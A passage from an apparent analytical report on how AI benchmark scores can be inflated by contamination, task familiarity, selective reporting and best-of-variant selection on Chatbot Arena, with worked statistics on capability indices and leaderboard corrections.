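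They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. That may be too strong. Developers also used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to produce some of the reasoning versions, so the preparation may have taught the base model the same skill. But the base model could catch up with only one labelled answer, which fits the suspicion of Yang, Wang and colleagues that it had already learned the mathematics in pretraining.

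### Fresh and altered questions

Many benchmarks, especially those for agents, have no training data that evaluators could use to equalise preparation. A simpler experiment is to write new questions similar to the old ones and check whether scores fall.

To equalise preparation, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. Human writers produced the problems without help from AI, and the team matched them to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on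 both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models with bigger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign of partial memorisation. The researchers considered whether leading developers had kept their training data cleaner, or whether strong models could solve new problems regardless of what they had memorised. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

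The small drops for leading models in 2024 are good evidence that these models didn't rely heavily on memorised answers. But practising word problems also helps models solve new ones, so practice may still have contributed substantially to the scores.

Scores for coding agents have fallen further on new tasks, though the comparisons are less careful. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent faults from software projects. The best agent fixed 19.25% of them, against 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. However, people had screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the new tasks may have been harder. A more informative comparison is within the new tasks, where the agent fixed 22.96% of faults from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. This suggests that familiarity with the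 projects gives an advantage of at least 4 points, much less than the 24-point difference between the two benchmarks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared agents on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April, and only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later ones.

Another approach is to alter tasks that models may already know. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication that ran the original and altered tasks in the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are 0.63 and 0.89 in log-odds, similar to the 0.8 used for attention in the earlier worked example. Some of each drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder.

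There are also signs of contamination. In the same replication, Kimi-K3.1-Pro output grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent benchmark, on 9 of 63 tasks. Its predecessor did so on one. Among base models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among four models. This penalty is too harsh, because the model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that the effect also varies by benchmark. Excluding contaminated tasks lowered the top agents' success rates by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on the related Multi-SWE-bench.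 Format practice may have mattered more than memorised answers in 2023 and 2024, but that doesn't show the same is true of every recent model.

### Does equal practice erase a real advantage?

Equal fine-tuning could make two models look alike by teaching the weaker one what the stronger one already knew, so the experiment is better at showing where a lead came from than whether it was valuable. This is roughly what happened on GSM8K. The newer models were better at solving word problems on release, which is a real skill, so much of their 19.1-point lead may have been domain gain. On MMLU, by contrast, the lead mostly disappeared when the evaluator removed the lettered options, so the newer models didn't know much more than the older ones.

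A more serious worry is that so much practice changes what the test measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K, and may have to reason through the next one, with a model that has seen 10,000 and can complete a familiar pattern. Once models have trained on 600,000 mathematics examples, GSM8K might no longer show that the newer ones reason better, even if they do.

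Models with more training compute still scored higher on GSM8K after fine-tuning, and the fitted formula explained 96% of the variation. In their study of rankings, Zhang and colleagues also measured how well base models, before any fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. The results agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. If those rankings were an artefact of fine-tuning, the earlier measurement should not have predicted them. For instruction-tuned models the average tau was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text. These findings suggest that equal practice preserves differences in general ability. They are weaker evidence about narrower strengths, such as coping with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

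The choice of training settings doesn't seem to explain the result either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older ones on their original settings, the MMLU difference shifted by only one point, from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

Two models that reach the same score after fine-tuning may have needed very different amounts of training data. *No Second Run* (2026) measures this by fine-tuning base models on the same data, testing them along the way and estimating how many examples each needs to reach a target score. If one model needs 1,000 examples and another needs 100,000, the first has an advantage on any task with little training data, but comparing only their final scores would not show this.

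### Closed frontier models

Outsiders can't easily repeat the 56-model experiment on the leading closed models, because some providers make fine-tuning difficult and the regression requires each model's training compute. For the latter reason, the original study included only models whose developers had disclosed how much data they used. A lab that has spent heavily on training environments may also have given its model more coding practice than an outside evaluator could match, and the evaluator would then mistake the remaining gap for general capability. The fall from 19.1 points to 0.5 therefore can't be used to estimate how much recent frontier progress comes from preparation.

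Outsiders can run other checks through a model's ordinary interface. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides one of a question's answer options and has the model guess the missing text, which should be hard unless the question was in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that some of the older questions were in their training data, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a statistical test that compares benchmarks to detect suspicious rises in scores after a benchmark's release.

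A benchmark's owner can also withhold some questions from developers. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it has access to all but 50 of them. A much higher score on the 250 accessible questions than on the 50 withheld ones would indicate a benchmark-specific gain. With so few questions, though, the gap would have to be roughly 15 percentage points to rule out chance for a model that solves about half of them.

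## Statistical comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks

Outsiders can compare closed models' scores on different benchmarks, even though they can't retrain the models. If lab attention inflates scores, models should look more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. Ho and colleagues tested this on models released from 2023 to 2025. The models looked 0.12 capability units better on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

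### Fitting the capability scale

The test relies on the researchers' method for placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's evaluations and the rest from outside sources. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores, because only models scored on several benchmarks help to link the benchmarks to one another.

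A least-squares program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all these numbers together until the S-curve formula fits the observed scores as closely as possible, with a small penalty on large values. The program uses no release dates or compute figures, so it assumes no trend over time. The method is least reliable for new benchmarks on which nearly every model does badly. Their scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

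The current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps the formula but uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other models. In its example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

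The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest. Epoch AI also rescales scores to account for random guessing and known errors. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a perfect model could have scored only 57% on those tiers.

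The index uses developers' own figures for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, nearly all of them old, so developers' choices about what to publish have limited influence on the scores of recent models. But those older benchmarks help connect early models with later ones. In Zhu's price study, which also takes its scores from Epoch AI, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that tie the scale together and 19% of those on the rest. Training aimed at a benchmark also raises the score regardless of who runs the test.

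### Splitting benchmarks by publication

Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had ever published a score on it. They described this choice of developers as somewhat arbitrary. They searched the companies' blog posts, papers and videos for these scores, and classified 26 of 41 benchmarks as optimized-for.

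Many of those 26 were old and easy, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks: Aider Polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. The researchers compared them with the ten unreported benchmarks that had scores for the most models.

Fitting capability separately on the two sets produces two scales that need not share a zero or a unit. To connect them, the researchers put one benchmark, the anchor, into both sets and fixed its difficulty and slope. They then calculated how much higher the models' capabilities were on the reported set, on average. Because the choice of anchor could affect the answer, they repeated the calculation with each benchmark in turn as the anchor and averaged the results. (The paper refers to 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

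The average gap was 0.12 units. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year of progress, but at its main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the gap is about 0.22 years, or 2.6 months. A sixth of a year would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that the paper estimates for the period after April 2024.

To find out how often chance would produce such a gap, the researchers ran a permutation test. For each anchor, they split the other benchmarks at random into two equal sets, added the anchor to both, and measured the gap again. They did this 100 times per anchor. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22, so none of the comparisons was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

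### What the test could have missed

A p-value of 0.22 means a gap at least this large would occur about 22% of the time if publication made no difference. It doesn't mean there is a 22% chance of an effect, or that the effect is zero. With only 19 benchmarks, random splits often produce sizeable gaps, so a real difference can be hard to distinguish from chance.

A gap would have needed to reach roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to pass the 5% threshold. This estimate is based on the average p-value of 0.22 and assumes that the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve. The range depends on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. By the same reasoning, the data would also be compatible with a true gap of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress. The 20 anchors are not 20 independent tests, because they reuse the same models and benchmarks.

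Whether a developer published a score is also a weak proxy for how much effort it put into improving that score. A single score in one announcement is enough to put a benchmark in the optimized-for group. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek found that most of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements. The group therefore mixes tests that every developer works on with tests that one developer may have run once.

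The unreported group has the opposite problem, because some of its benchmarks closely resemble reported ones. OSUniverse (unreported) and OSWorld (reported) both test whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface. GSO, also unreported, tests whether coding agents can make software run faster. Training for OSWorld or SWE-bench Verified probably raises scores on these benchmarks too, which shrinks the gap between the groups. The comparison also excludes models with scaffolds built for one benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for measuring general capability, but it removes some of the clearest cases of effort aimed at a single test.

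Even with perfect labels, the shared anchor would limit what the test can detect. A boost, A, that every model shares looks the same as an easier benchmark. The fitting program is free to choose the difficulty of every benchmark except the anchor, so it can absorb such a boost and leave all the capabilities unchanged. Attention that grows in proportion to capability can disappear in the same way. If A is always a fraction g of C, then:

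α(C + gC − D) = α(1 + g)(C − D/(1 + g))

The right-hand side is the ordinary formula with a steeper slope and a different difficulty. If g is 0.2, the program can fit the boosted scores by making the slopes 20% steeper, without raising any model's estimated capability. The 0.12 units therefore don't estimate the average boost from attention. A gap can arise in other ways, for instance if models without a score on the anchor got more attention than the rest. But the gap can be small even if all the models shared a large boost.

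The test compares average capability levels, but forecasts depend on how fast capability grows. Two sets of benchmarks could give the same average even if one set made newer models look too strong and older models look too weak. Ho and colleagues checked how the growth rate changed when they dropped benchmarks at random, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This is reassuring about the choice of benchmarks in general, but each random selection still mixes reported and unreported benchmarks, so the check doesn't test whether the two kinds give different growth rates.

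Comparing growth between reported and unreported benchmarks would run into the same problem with units. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which covers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method scales every index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

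### Differences between developers

A developer's attention to a benchmark is easier to detect when other developers give that benchmark less attention. All models on a benchmark share the same fitted difficulty and slope, so these parameters cannot easily account for an advantage that only one company's models have. That advantage appears in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

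Ho and colleagues found that the single scale usually predicted scores well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. One exception was SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and less for images, while Google DeepMind did the reverse.

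These two benchmarks were chosen after all the results were known, so some of the pattern may be chance. GeoBench was also unreported, so the publication test treats it as unaffected by developers' attention. That would be wrong if Google DeepMind's work on images raised its models' scores on GeoBench.

Epoch AI's study of "Claudiness" tested for such patterns across all the benchmarks at once. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most remaining variation. Epoch AI included benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models.

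The first component captured about half the variation, and its weights largest in magnitude were all positive, so it resembles general capability. The second component barely stood out from noise. Its weights were positive for benchmarks on which Claude models do relatively well and negative for those on which they do relatively badly. The table lists the largest weights alongside Ho and colleagues' classification.

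| Benchmark | Weight in second component | Had a developer reported a score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | +0.42 | No |
| OSUniverse | +0.37 | No |
| OSWorld | +0.35 | Yes |
| Factorio Learning Environment | +0.33 | No |
| VideoMME | −0.35 | Yes |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | −0.28 | No |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 | Yes (FrontierMath as a whole) |

Three of the four benchmarks with large positive weights were unreported. All four measure how well models work as agents, so the most likely explanation is that Anthropic's work on agents improved its models on agent tasks well beyond the benchmarks in developers' announcements. In the publication test, much of that gain would have counted toward the unreported benchmarks.

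The five models at the other end of the component all came from OpenAI, so the component might equally describe OpenAI's priorities. The method for filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the contrast. It uses scores from a model's nearest neighbours, which are often from the same company, and this makes the company's models look more alike.

### Why high correlations fit both explanations

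These differences between developers are small compared with the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but the data are limited, since two benchmarks may share as few as five models. It is also unclear whether benchmarks agree more within a field than between fields, because Epoch AI's summary and its description of the analysis disagree about which figure is which.

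Such agreement fits both the "deep" world, where models have one underlying ability, and the "contingent" world, where developers improve separate abilities. In the contingent world, a 2026 model beats a 2023 model on mathematics, coding and office work because developers have spent three more years improving each separately.

Separate abilities can produce a correlation like Epoch AI's if both improve over time. Suppose mathematics and coding abilities each rise by one unit a year. Suppose also that, among models released at the same time, the two abilities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of half a unit. The correlation between them is then 0.75 for models spread evenly over three years, but 0.25 for models spread evenly over a single year. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025,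 and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

Removing the effect of release date should therefore help separate the two worlds, and Zhu's leaderboard study tried this. A single organisation ran all the tests with the same harness, so developers' own elicitation and selective reporting had little influence on the data. Across 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three common factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. After Zhu adjusted for release date, this share fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the drop was 24 points. Kearns had similarly adjusted for model size on an older leaderboard, and according to Zhu, the average correlation there fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

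Both studies still found considerable agreement after adjusting for release date, which is some evidence for a shared ability. But developers releasing models in the same month may differ in resources, and a richer developer can pay for more training in every field. Adjusting for the date doesn't correct for that difference, and it removes real progress along with any growth in attention.

Zhu also tested whether a single index loses useful information. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically significant with linear methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, so the evidence for several abilities rather than one depends partly on the method.

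Newer models look just as one-dimensional when researchers analyse individual questions. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) studied software that chooses which model should answer each request. Such software could exploit specialisation, for example if one model were better at law and another at coding. The researchers ran 26 language models on questions from 17 benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model that gave each language model a single ability, then allowed up to eight further dimensions of specialisation. The probability that the statistical model typically assigned to the actual result rose only from about 76% to 79%, even under conditions designed to favour specialisation.

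The models tested ranged from cheap to expensive, so differences in overall ability were bound to dominate the results. Wang and colleagues note that specialisation can still matter among frontier models, and that choosing a model by type of task worked better on an older, more varied collection. Developers may since have come to target the same abilities, as the contingent view would predict, but a stronger common ability would also explain the change.

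*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reaches a similar result within one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. One general factor dominated the answers of 29 models to 428 questions. According to the study's simulations, even this few models would probably have revealed separate abilities for each subject if those abilities had a correlation of 0.8 or lower, but the data could not rule out separate abilities that were more closely correlated. A similar simulation would have shown how large an effect had to be for the publication test to detect it.

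None of these 2026 studies divides benchmarks by whether developers report them, so they don't repeat Ho and colleagues' test. Epoch AI suggests instead finding an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. The choice of benchmark would also be biased, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more notice.

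The answer matters for forecasts because in a contingent world, Epoch AI writes, every percentage point "must be paid for", so an ability that nobody worked to improve could fall well behind the trend.

### Public and private tests

Dividing benchmarks by whether their questions are public may be better than dividing them by whether developers report scores on them, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs WeirdML, compares closed models with open models, whose weights anyone can download, on nine public and eight private benchmarks.

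For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model first passed each one and how many months later an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In the latest results, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

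The team suspects that developers of open models train more closely to public tests or fail to filter all the test questions out of their training data. Unlike the publication test, this comparison has an outside reference point, which is closed models' scores on the same benchmarks. But it measures only how much more open models gain from public tests than closed ones do. If both groups gained equally, open models would lag closed ones by the same amount on public and private benchmarks, however large the gain.

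Some of the difference may have other causes. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems, and closed models had already been tested on ARC-AGI's semi-private questions. Both could inflate closed models' scores on these supposedly private benchmarks and exaggerate the lag. Some evaluators also run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse. The data are uneven because many of the older public scores came from developers.

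Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on the ECI, which combines public and private benchmarks. That is close to the lag on public benchmarks and about half the lag on private ones.

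## Which results developers publish

AI developers rarely highlight the same benchmarks. The most common one in 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the release announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Most of the 231 benchmarks in their collection were each used by only one developer, and 27 of the 139 releases mentioned no benchmark.

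Different groups of developers also favour different benchmarks. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranked first for open-weight models and fourteenth for closed ones. A trend built from announced results would therefore overrepresent open-weight models if it used LiveCodeBench, and Western models if it used GPQA Diamond.

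During 2025, announcements featured mathematics, coding and reasoning less often and agent tasks more often. The topics of new benchmarks shifted in a similar way. The collection includes 14 mathematics benchmarks from 2024 and eight from 2025, while the number of coding benchmarks fell from nine to seven. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks came out in 2025.

The researchers used their own categories because developers label benchmarks inconsistently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. Some developers called it a reasoning test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". One researcher assigned the categories and the others reviewed them, so borderline cases could have been categorized differently.

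A shift like this can make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose log-odds scores rise by 0.5 a year on mathematics tests and by 1.5 a year on agent tests. If agent tests make up 20% of the published results, average growth is 0.7 a year. If their share rises to 80%, the average becomes 1.3, although neither kind of score is rising faster. Forecasters could avoid this by following a fixed set of benchmarks, but few benchmarks appear in enough announcements for that.

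The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the shift began earlier or continued into 2026. It also leaves out system cards, the longer documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. System cards probably include some of the scores missing from announcements.

### Reasons for a missing score

A developer might leave out a score because the test is saturated, running it costs too much, the result was poor, or the company now wants to promote a different ability. Only some of these reasons bias a trend, so forecasters would like to know which applied.

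In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared published scores for Indian models with those of leading models from elsewhere. They wrote "not reported" wherever they found no score. The developer may not have run the test, may have kept the result private or left it out for strategic reasons, or may have a model to which the test did not apply. The study does not separate these cases because the public record doesn't show which one applies.

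None of the four leading models in the comparison had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that does much worse on harder tests, scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Saturation is a convincing explanation for the missing scores, since the leading developers had little to gain from publishing another score near the ceiling.

Coding is less clear. Claude Opus 5 had the highest published score on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%, but Agarwal and Jain found no published scores for it on three other coding benchmarks: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. GPT-5.6 had the top published score on all three, between 73.0% and 88.8%, so at least two of them were not close to saturation. Anthropic may have left out those three benchmarks to save money, to feature other tests, or because Claude came second. A reader who saw only those three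 benchmarks might wrongly conclude that Claude was weak at coding.

Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. Sarvam reported 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where the best score among the leading models was 64.7%. It also reported 49.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where the best score was 91.2%. These results make it less likely that Sarvam hides every poor result, but they don't explain why the company reported nothing on the harder coding benchmarks. Ten of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports had no published scores in any of the eight fields studied, and some may not have a finished model to test.

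Known errors in a benchmark seem to do little to stop developers from reporting results on it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the announcements Baack and colleagues studied came after that report.

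### The best of several variants

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores using this formula:

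P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, estimated how many unreleased models developers were testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 of these pairings and asked the models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin. Developers could see each variant's score privately and did not have to release the variants that did badly. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

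Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose scores follow a bell curve around the same average. Each score has about a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above that average, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. The best of the ten has about an even chance of exceeding that level, and its expected score is 1.54 standard deviations above the average.

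The gain in points depends on how widely the scores vary. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation due to chance is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Variants may also differ in how much voters really like them. If those real differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's illustrative value, the total is √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points.

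| Variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | Gain if variants are identical | Gain if variants differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 points | 39 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

The paper's own simulation is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different results. In a summary, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and appendix, 20 variants raise it by about 50. The 100-point gain would require a standard deviation of 65 points, and the 50-point gain 27. The appendix also approximates the gain from N variants as √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which gives 2.15 for ten variants instead of 1.54.

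Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, that gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference.

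### The Arena operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, called the simulation's variance arbitrary and said its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table for identical variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argued that the simulation fails to distinguish picking a better variant from picking a lucky one. It said that helping developers find the better variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in.

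They are right to separate the two, and luck accounts for only a small part of the gain when variants really differ. In the example with ten different variants, the best one scores 32 points above the average. About 29 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, because real differences account for about 91% of the variance (20² out of 21²). The other 3 or so are luck, but Singh and colleagues' formula counts all 32 as bias.

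Even a real advantage with Arena's voters may not carry over to other tasks. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered differed from the one it released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks (cited in Branford and Kraft). If a developer does this, its table of results can show a combination of strengths that no single model has.

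Singh and colleagues also showed that training on Arena data can produce a narrow gain. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that the experiment is weak evidence about human votes because an AI judge grades ArenaHard. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact size of the gain, but the MMLU result still suggests that much of it was specific to Arena-style requests.

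Selecting the best variant matters most to a forecaster when the practice changes. A developer that always tests ten equally varied variants gets the same 32-point boost every year, so the slope of its trend stays correct. If it tests one variant in the first year and ten in the second, the trend includes a 32-point rise that will not recur. Going from ten variants to 20 adds only 7 more points. Greater variety among the variants would also raise the best score, even if their number stayed the same. Singh and colleagues collected only three months of pairings, so their data can't show how the number or variety of variants has changed over the years.

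The operators also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. They said that any developer could test several variants and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. They pointed to rules published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, that allowed only publicly available models to appear on it. This restriction excludes models that nobody else can use, but it also leaves the scores of rejected variants unpublished.

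In their reply, the operators promised to mark some scores as provisional. Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), go further. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that lists a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules. These changes address lucky scores and switched models, but neither version includes the fixed limit on the number of variants, or the requirement to publish all results, that Singh and colleagues had recommended.

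### Selection on ordinary benchmarks

Developers gain less from picking the luckiest variant of a model when all the variants answer the same benchmark questions, because they tend to get the same ones right. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between the answers of eight models built from Llama 2. Luck that all the variants share doesn't separate their scores, so the standard deviation relevant to picking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − 0.79), or 0.46. On a 500-question test where every variant's true score is 80%, the best of ten would typically score 1.3 points above the average, compared with 2.8 points if their answers were unrelated.

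Record scores tend to be slightly too high even when developers publish everything, because the top score on a long leaderboard usually reflects some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect for 14 leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which lists 173 models, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and correcting for luck lowers their scores to 78.3%. The correction lowers the top score by more than a point on seven of the 14 leaderboards. Corrections of this size hardly matter for a trend over several years, but they can matter when a forecaster asks whether the latest model beat the previous record. On 12 of the leaderboards, the data were insufficient to identify a single best model.

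### Differences in test conditions

Two developers who publish scores on the same benchmark may have run it differently. In 2023, Google reported that a Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. Outside researchers also used five examples but got 65.22%, according to *GardenBench* (2026). Time limits also affect scores. Agarwal and Jain list GPT-5.6's score on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, as 25 with two hours and 35 with six.

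If each developer kept its own test conditions fixed, comparisons between developers would be unreliable, but each developer's trend would still have the right slope. The slope becomes too steep when a developer gives each new model more time, more attempts or better tools than the last. Some of these changes may be good elicitation, since newer models can make better use of extra time. A forecaster can separate the model's improvement from the effect of the new conditions only if the developer also runs the older model under those conditions.

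Developers seldom publish enough detail for others to check their results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 published results covering 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported a score. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported scores for 180 combinations. The developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Only the developer had reported scores for 15.1% of combinations involving agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Developers increasingly highlight agent benchmarks, whose results depend heavily on tools and time limits. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports on chemical and biological tests also vary considerably between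 developers.

### What independent testing can fix

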